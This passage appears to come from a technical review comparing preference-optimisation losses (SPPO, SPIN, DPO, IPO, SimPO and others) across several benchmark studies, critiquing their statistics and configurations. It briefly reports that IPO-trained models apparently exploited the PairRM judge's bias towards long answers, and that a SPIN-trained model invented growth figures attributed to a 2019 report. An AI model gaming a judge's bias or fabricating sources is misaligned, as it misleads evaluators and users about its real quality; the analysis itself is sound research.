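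The convergence theorem for SPPO gives no useful guarantee for these runs either. It applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, and requires η to shrink as the number of rounds grows. With η at 1,000, the highest win rate that the inequality in the proof can guarantee for this average policy against its best opponent is 0.05%.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds. They ran DPO and IPO the same way, generating new responses in each round and judging them with the same small preference model, PairRM. The first three columns of results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two are scores after the third round. The leaderboard average covers six tests, including GSM8K.

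| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GSM8K | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17.11 | | | 41.93 | 65.74 |
| DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 32.30 | 64.52 |
| IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 37.45 | 64.72 |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 42.68 | 66.40 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison of the losses, because all three methods start from the same model and so learn from the same kind of responses. In that round, every method gains at least 6.7 points and SPPO leads by only 1. Much of the shared gain is possible without training, since the untrained model reached a win rate of 22.45% when it wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked one.

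The losses' results diverge in later rounds, when each model learns from its own outputs. By then the loss has also shaped the training data, so the final gap of 6.2 points between SPPO and DPO reflects both the loss and the data. DPO's GSM8K score falls by almost 10 points and IPO's by 4.5. SPPO avoids that drop, although its leaderboard average peaks at 66.75 in the second round and then declines slightly. On MT-Bench, SPPO scored below the starting model's 7.51 for two rounds (7.21 and 7.49) before reaching 7.59, while DPO ended at 7.09.

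The DPO baseline may be weak. The company Snorkel had published a model trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, also using PairRM. It scored 26.39% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.58 on MT-Bench. Compared with that model, SPPO's lead is about two thirds smaller on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly disappears on MT-Bench. The Snorkel model's GSM8K score was still only 36.77.

SPPO also uses more information than DPO and IPO, because it trains on estimated win rates rather than only on which response won. Estimating each win rate from two responses instead of five hardly changed the final result (28.26%), so the additional comparisons don't explain the lead. The estimates could still help by distinguishing clear wins from narrow ones, but Wu and colleagues did not test SPPO with plain win-or-lose labels.

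Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage over IPO to its close connection with policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. But Calandriello and colleagues showed that online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play, so this connection doesn't distinguish SPPO from IPO. A more concrete difference is average answer length, which grew from 1,676 characters to 2,760 with IPO and 2,163 with SPPO. When PairRM itself was the judge, IPO beat SPPO in the last round. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

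None of these runs isolates the effect of fresh samples, because each round uses a different third of the prompts as well as new responses. SPPO collects a large set of responses at the start of each round and then trains on it, which Rosset and colleagues call a batched on-policy method. A useful control would apply the SPPO loss to the starting model's responses to all three sets of prompts. The closest evidence is from DNO, where Rosset and colleagues kept the loss fixed and found that fresh samples added 4 points.

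With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 38.77% in three rounds. The TruthfulQA score rose by 6.4 points and the GSM8K score fell by 1. The paper has no DPO or IPO results for this model, so the larger gain can't be credited to the loss.

### SPIN: the model's own answer always loses

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start from an ordinary SFT dataset. For each prompt, the dataset's answer is the preferred response and a new answer from the current model is the rejected one. According to the toolkit paper *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), the loss is identical to DPO's, and the newly trained model replaces the reference model after each round.

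The dataset's answer is always labelled preferred and the model's answer rejected, even when the model's is better. Training can still settle, because the updates cancel on average once the model produces each answer as often as the dataset does. Suppose both produce answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. C is then preferred to A in 6% of pairs, and A is preferred to C in another 6%. If training introduces a margin of 1 between them, the combined loss for the two orders rises from 1.39 to 1.63. The loss is therefore lowest if the model stays as it is, and Chen and colleagues prove this for any decreasing convex loss.

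Their theorem identifies a resting point but doesn't show that training reaches it. With λ in the role of β, the earlier formula for DPO's optimal policy gives the result of a fully trained round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With λ at 1, a fully trained round makes the model match the dataset. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds, which raises the ratio of the dataset's probability to the model's to the tenth power. If the dataset favours one of two answers by 60 to 40 and the model starts at 50 to 50, a fully trained round moves the model to 98 to 2. The next round moves it almost entirely to the other answer. With two answers, these swings shrink only if λ is above 0.5. In practice, each round stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. Chen and colleagues also raised λ to 5 for the fourth round.

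They tested SPIN on a Mistral-based 7B model with 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data:

| Training | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| another epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

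GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of SPIN's total gain. Training longer on the first round's answers did not match a second round, which suggests that fresh answers matter. But the second round also trained on twice as many examples, because it kept the old answers and added new ones.

Chen and colleagues describe the preferred answers as human, but the dataset consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN therefore taught a small model to imitate a stronger one, with uneven results. In the dataset, the answer to a question about the economic growth of the English town of Horsham is that the model has no access to current data. After three rounds of SPIN, the small model began its answer with the same disclaimer but then gave exact growth rates, which it attributed to a 2019 report.

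### Does the SPIN loss become meaningless?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that SPIN becomes unstable as the model improves, because when the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the margin is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. That holds for identical answers, but a model that matches the dataset's distribution still usually writes a different answer. On those pairs the loss penalises unnecessary margins, as the example with A and C showed.

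The instability itself may be real. In their experiments, SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell, whereas Chen and colleagues still saw a gain of 0.19 points in their last round. The decline could come from overshooting with a small λ or from the noise of having only one new answer per prompt.

Their alternative gives each response its own term. With equal numbers of dataset and model answers, the loss is

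$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\log\sigma(\rho_w)-\log\sigma(-\rho_l)$$

If both log-ratios fall to -5, SPIN still gives the two responses equal weight. SPACE pushes the dataset's answer up with a coefficient of 0.993 and the model's answer down with a coefficient of only 0.007. It also has no λ, and its exact minimum is the dataset's distribution, so a fully trained round doesn't overshoot. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to about 12 points on individual benchmarks, such as from 23.63% to 35.90% on IFEval. They attribute the gains to the separate terms, but removing λ may also have contributed.

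Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that SPIN also left the dataset's answers with higher implicit rewards than the model's own, but lower log-probabilities. Both can be true because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model. If a dataset answer rises from -150 to -140 and the model's answer falls from -100 to -105, the dataset answer has the higher implicit reward, but the model's answer is still far more likely.

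T-SPIN removes the reference model, so its loss compares log-probabilities directly. It also adds an answer from the initial model, which should rank below the current model's answer. The comparison with the annotated answer therefore pushes the current model's answer down, while the comparison with the initial model's answer pushes it up. As written, the loss sums log-probabilities without dividing by length. When Meng and colleagues tried this in SimPO, the model produced long, repetitive text. T-SPIN nevertheless matched or beat SFT on some tasks with a quarter of the annotated data.

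### Do DPO and SPPO share one objective?

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, claims that some self-play losses are equivalent to DPO. Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, reduces preference losses to a standard form and counts two methods as equivalent if their forms match. Of 33 methods, it puts ten in the same class as DPO, including SPPO, INPO and DNO.

The worked example for SPPO contains the claim that its objective is the same as DPO's, based only on a margin that equals DPO's margin. It omits the SPPO loss. The first and last rows of the table with $a$ and $b$ refute the claim. Both rows have a margin of 1, but their SPPO losses are 0 and 50, so the SPPO loss cannot be a function of the margin alone.

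Opal's own rules support the same conclusion. Gaikwad puts IPO in a separate class from DPO because IPO's loss is squared instead of logistic, and SPPO's loss is squared too. GRPO fails the test because its treatment of a pair depends on the other responses in the batch, as does SPPO's. Suppose one response is certain to beat another. If the other three samples all fall between them, the win rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and the targets are +400 and -400. If the other three tie with both, the win rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the targets shrink to +100 and -100.

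Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they agree on which responses rank higher, and accepts that equivalent methods can have different gradients and end with different parameters. This is a weak condition for methods that train a policy. Suppose a model gives two responses equal probability and 90% of judges prefer the first. With β and η both at 1, both methods rank the first response higher, but fully trained DPO gives it a probability of 90% and one round of SPPO gives it about 60%.

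At the start of a round, when the log-ratios are zero and the two win rates are equally far from one half, DPO, IPO and SPPO each push equally hard on the preferred and rejected responses. With η at 1,000, SPPO continues to do so for most of the round.

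## What comparative benchmark studies show

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a new loss, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Independent comparisons reduce this bias by training many methods on the same model and data. Three such studies have tested DPO against several of its variants since 2024. Their rankings disagree, and none reports how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses changed.

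### Rankings change with the starting model and the task

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. (CPO is DPO without a reference model and with a likelihood term on the preferred response.) They started from an SFT model, from the pretrained model without SFT, and from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Every run used the UltraFeedback preference data for one epoch. These are the GSM8K scores:

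| Starting model | SFT baseline | DPO | IPO | CPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.76 | 30.62 | 31.31 | 27.89 | 34.72 |
| pretrained model | 26.76 | 36.01 | 19.86 | 34.19 | 42.15 |
| instruction-tuned model | 37.68 | 33.58 | 38.05 | 38.51 | 38.28 |

KTO leads clearly in the first two rows. In the third row, KTO, CPO and IPO score within half a point of one another, and DPO scores 4 points below the baseline. IPO changes the most, from 22 points behind KTO to nearly level with it.

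Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently beats the other methods in all three settings. Their MT-Bench results contradict this, since IPO scored highest on the instruction-tuned model (7.60, compared with 7.51 for KTO and DPO). They also report that DPO averaged 65.64 on seven reasoning tests, below the SFT model's 66.09, but DPO's seven scores actually average 68.29, second only to KTO's 68.83. Each result comes from a single run, and all four losses used a β of 0.1, although the same β doesn't have the same effect in each.

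Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned their methods more evenly. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge the best model from each algorithm against the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows how often each algorithm's model won. REINFORCE is an old and simple reinforcement-learning algorithm.

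| Method | TL;DR (summaries) | Anthropic-HH (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but on dialogue it hardly beats the SFT model, and its win rate is 18 points below DPO's. That gap is too large to be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. It may not come from the loss, though, because their version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, and they don't say whether IPO did too.

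The judge is another weak point, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the time, so DPO's 69% win rate would mean that it was better on almost all of them. That is hard to believe of a model with 2 billion parameters. More likely, the errors are systematic and favour some methods, perhaps because the judge and the reward model used in training both come from the Gemma family.

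DPO beats PPO by about 10 points in this study. In 2024, the debate was mainly about these two methods, and the evidence tended to favour PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* argued for PPO. According to Spangher and colleagues' summary, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could be slightly better on several benchmarks. DPO may have done better in the later study partly because it received fresh preferences.

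### Twenty losses on one small model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the largest test of the losses themselves. All methods shared the same code for loading the model, feeding it data and updating it, so that only the loss differed. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on preference pairs produced by self-play on GSM8K's training problems, with five random seeds for each of 20 losses. These are the GSM8K results for half of them:

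| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43% | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
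| APO | 48.07% | 2.73 | -1.70 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | -11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. Li compares this with the work of Lucic and colleagues (2018), who found in a controlled test that most variants of GANs, an earlier kind of image generator, did no better than the original.

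Li grouped the losses by features such as whether they use a reference model and found no pattern in the ranking. But five of the six best losses (ORPO, DPOP, SPPO, Cal-DPO and CPO) have a term that acts on the preferred response separately and can keep its probability from falling. This is only weak evidence that such a term helps, because KTO and APO also have anchors and rank lower, and I would expect some grouping chosen after seeing the results to fit them by chance.

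The pattern fits the training data, since the preferred response to a maths problem is usually correct and so worth imitating. In a separate comparison, SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.36%, more than any of the 20 losses, including the best of them, ORPO, which is mostly SFT.

### What five seeds can detect

A test that finds no significant difference has not shown that two losses are equal. It may simply have been too small. Researchers measure effects of this kind with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation between runs. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.8. The standard calculation for comparing two averages gives much lower figures:

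| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting d = 0.8 with five seeds | 20% | 2% |
| Smallest d with an 80% chance of detection | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Seeds per loss for an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.8 | 26 | 49 |

With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27, a d of 3.4 is a difference of almost 8 points, so a loss function that improved accuracy by 4 points would usually fail Li's test. The uncorrected 95% confidence intervals are 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's lead and 0.8 to 6.9 points for DPOP's. Both leads would narrowly remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a 10% false discovery rate.

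Showing that two losses are equally good requires an equivalence test like the one Yuan used. The hinge loss averages only 0.11 points above DPO, but even it would fail such a test with a limit of 2 points either way, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from about -2.7 to +2.9.

Li also discovered after the main runs that the training code ignored the seed when ordering the data, so runs with different seeds were exact copies. An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with identical loss values on all five seeds, which suggests that the fault affected this experiment too. Identical models should get identical scores, because the evaluation always picks the most likely token. Yet the results show a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every loss function. Li doesn't explain this variation, and all the p-values depend on it.

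Li then fixed the fault and reran five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.24% and DPO 49.08%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. Before the fix, DPO, IPO and KTO had been within 1.2 points of one another, close to Li's estimate of how much the choice of loss affects the score. After the fix, the gap was 3.2 points. The reruns are few, but they suggest that DPO and IPO do differ on this task.

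### SimPO with an unusual beta

The only significant result in Li's study concerns SimPO, which was badly configured. Li says the variants ran with their published default settings, but SimPO's β was 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5.

Li set SimPO's offset γ to 0.5. With β at 2, the difference between the two rewards matches this offset when the gap in average log-probability per token is 0.25. With β at 0.1, the gap has to reach 5, which means that a typical token in the preferred response is 148 times as likely as one in the rejected response. The pair weight therefore barely fades:

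| Gap per token | Weight factor, β = 2 | Weight factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Li's SimPO gives pairs that the model already separates clearly almost as much weight as other pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could degenerate without its weight, which shrinks as the model separates a pair more clearly, so SimPO's nearly constant weighting may explain much of its poor score. A run with β at 2 would show whether it does.

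Li may also have judged Cal-DPO too harshly in describing its training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. If β was also 0.1 in the Cal-DPO runs, the two squared terms alone add up to 50 at the start, so the loss fell during training.

### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also trained larger Qwen 2.5 models, and at 7 billion parameters SimPO moved from last place to first with the same β. The strict score credits only answers in the required format, while the flexible score is based on a number found anywhere in the output, normally the last one.

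| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36% | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| DPO | 49.08% | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| IPO | 52.24% | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO | 51.15% | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| SimPO | 38.67% | 85.82% | 80.97% |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of five, 4 points behind DPO. Li takes its higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But flexible scoring can only miss a correctly formatted answer by extracting a different number. SimPO's model therefore probably often kept writing after it had answered, and it is debatable whether that counts as good formatting.

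SimPO's strict lead over DPO is also small, at 26 of the 1,319 test problems, or about 1.4 standard errors. The second seed at this size was a copy of the first.

Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, so they differ from the 1.5B models in training method as well as size. To separate the two factors, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO on a 3B model with and without LoRA and found little difference. This makes LoRA a less likely cause of the reversal but doesn't rule it out at 7B. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was also low for LoRA (Yuan's was 50 times higher), which may be why SFT gained only 0.6 points over the starting model.

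Format affects scores even more at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. After DPO, the original run scored 16.5% and 42.9%. DPO therefore appears to raise the score by about 6 points under strict scoring but lower it by 20 under flexible scoring. Much of the 50-point effect that Li attributes to model size probably also comes from larger models following the format.

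On other tests, the methods hardly differed. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of them scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of competition problems, and every trained model's average on three general benchmarks was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Li infers that the choice of method matters mainly on the trained task. That is reasonable, but when training leaves a score unchanged, the result doesn't show which loss would do better if training did change it. The runs also seem to have been short. If each micro-batch held one prompt, as the stated batch size implies, three epochs came to only 150 updates, and the losses differ least at the start of training.

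### Self-play under equal conditions

Li applied the SPPO loss to a fixed set of pairs, without generating new responses from each updated model, so the result doesn't test self-play as Wu and colleagues designed it. SPPO scored 2.84 points higher than DPO, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 5.7, which is weak evidence in favour of separate targets for the preferred and rejected responses.

*S-SPPO* (2026), which proposes a semantically calibrated version of SPPO, describes a well-controlled comparison of SPPO with iterative DPO and IPO, in which the response-generation procedure, preference model and training pipeline stay the same and only the loss changes. However, its three length-controlled win rates for IPO are identical to those that Wu and colleagues published for SPPO's baselines in 2024. New training runs are unlikely to reproduce all three to two decimal places, so these rows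 appear to repeat the old results and don't independently confirm them.

### Why scores and probabilities can disagree

Benchmarks score the text a model writes, while the log-probabilities in earlier sections describe fixed texts that the model may never write. With greedy decoding, which Li and Yuan both used, the model always outputs the most likely token, so the size of a displacement does not determine its effect on accuracy. If the probability of the right number falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still outputs it, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the answer wrong if a wrong number becomes more likely.

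Format is a second source of disagreement. The 3B results show that a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because of how it formatted the answer. Strict matching also produced an apparent collapse in scores on Yuan's extraction task.

Where another model judges the answers, length can change the score. The IPO results in *S-SPPO* show this well:

| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
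|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.77% | 23.78% | 1,693 |
| 2 | 23.38% | 21.08% | 2,660 |
| 3 | 22.47% | 20.06% | 2,760 |

Between the first and second rounds, answers grew by more than half. The plain win rate rose by 2.6 points, which on its own would suggest that the second round had helped, but the length-corrected win rate fell by 2.7 points. A loss function that changes answer length can therefore score higher or lower on such a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with how it treats the two responses in a pair.

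The margin can't replace a benchmark either. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7B models with DPO at many values of β. For LLaMA-2-7B on logic tasks, the margin and reasoning ability had a correlation of -0.91, so the model with the largest margin would tend to reason badly. This result covers one model on one kind of task, and β affects both quantities, so the correlation doesn't show that a growing margin damages reasoning. The other families behaved differently, with Mistral-7B doing well on the logic tests only in a narrow band around a β of 0.01 and Qwen-1.5-7B showing smooth trade-offs.

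A large margin was also a bad sign in the Gate-DPO experiments, where it came with the largest falls in the preferred response's probability.

### How to isolate the within-pair weight

None of these studies isolates the effect of the within-pair weight. ORPO differs from DPO in its reference model, length normalisation and likelihood term all at once. DPOP comes closer to isolating the effect, but its penalty also changes the pair weight, as do the factors in Flex-DPO and DPO-Shift.

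A cleaner experiment would keep DPO's pair weight and change only the two coefficients:

$$\text{update}\;\propto\;\sigma(-m)\,\big[k_w\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-k_l\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, and the optimiser treats $\sigma(-m)$ as a constant. Researchers would set the ratio $k_w/k_l$ to 0.5, 1 (plain DPO), 2, 4 and 8 and keep the sum of the two coefficients fixed. The margins would still develop differently in each run, so a stricter version would take the values of $\sigma(-m)$ from a recorded DPO run on the same pairs.

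Runs that weight preferred and rejected responses in different ratios may also move the model by different amounts. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the reference model, as well as after the same number of steps, would show whether an improvement comes from a better balance or only from a change in training strength.

The experiment needs at least two datasets. In one, the preferred responses should be correct solutions, which are worth imitating. In the other, they should be worse than the model's own answers but better than the rejected ones. If the anchored losses did well in Li's study because the preferred solutions were good, a high ratio should help on the first dataset and hurt on the second. Researchers should record strict and flexible accuracy, as well as the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of new, correct answers.

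Such a study would be cheap on a small model. If accuracy varies by 2 points between seeds, detecting a 2-point difference from plain DPO would take about 24 seeds per ratio, or 120 runs per dataset, assuming four comparisons and a Bonferroni correction. A DPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took Li 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, so the training would take about 40 GPU-hours per dataset and cost around $120 at the price Li gives.
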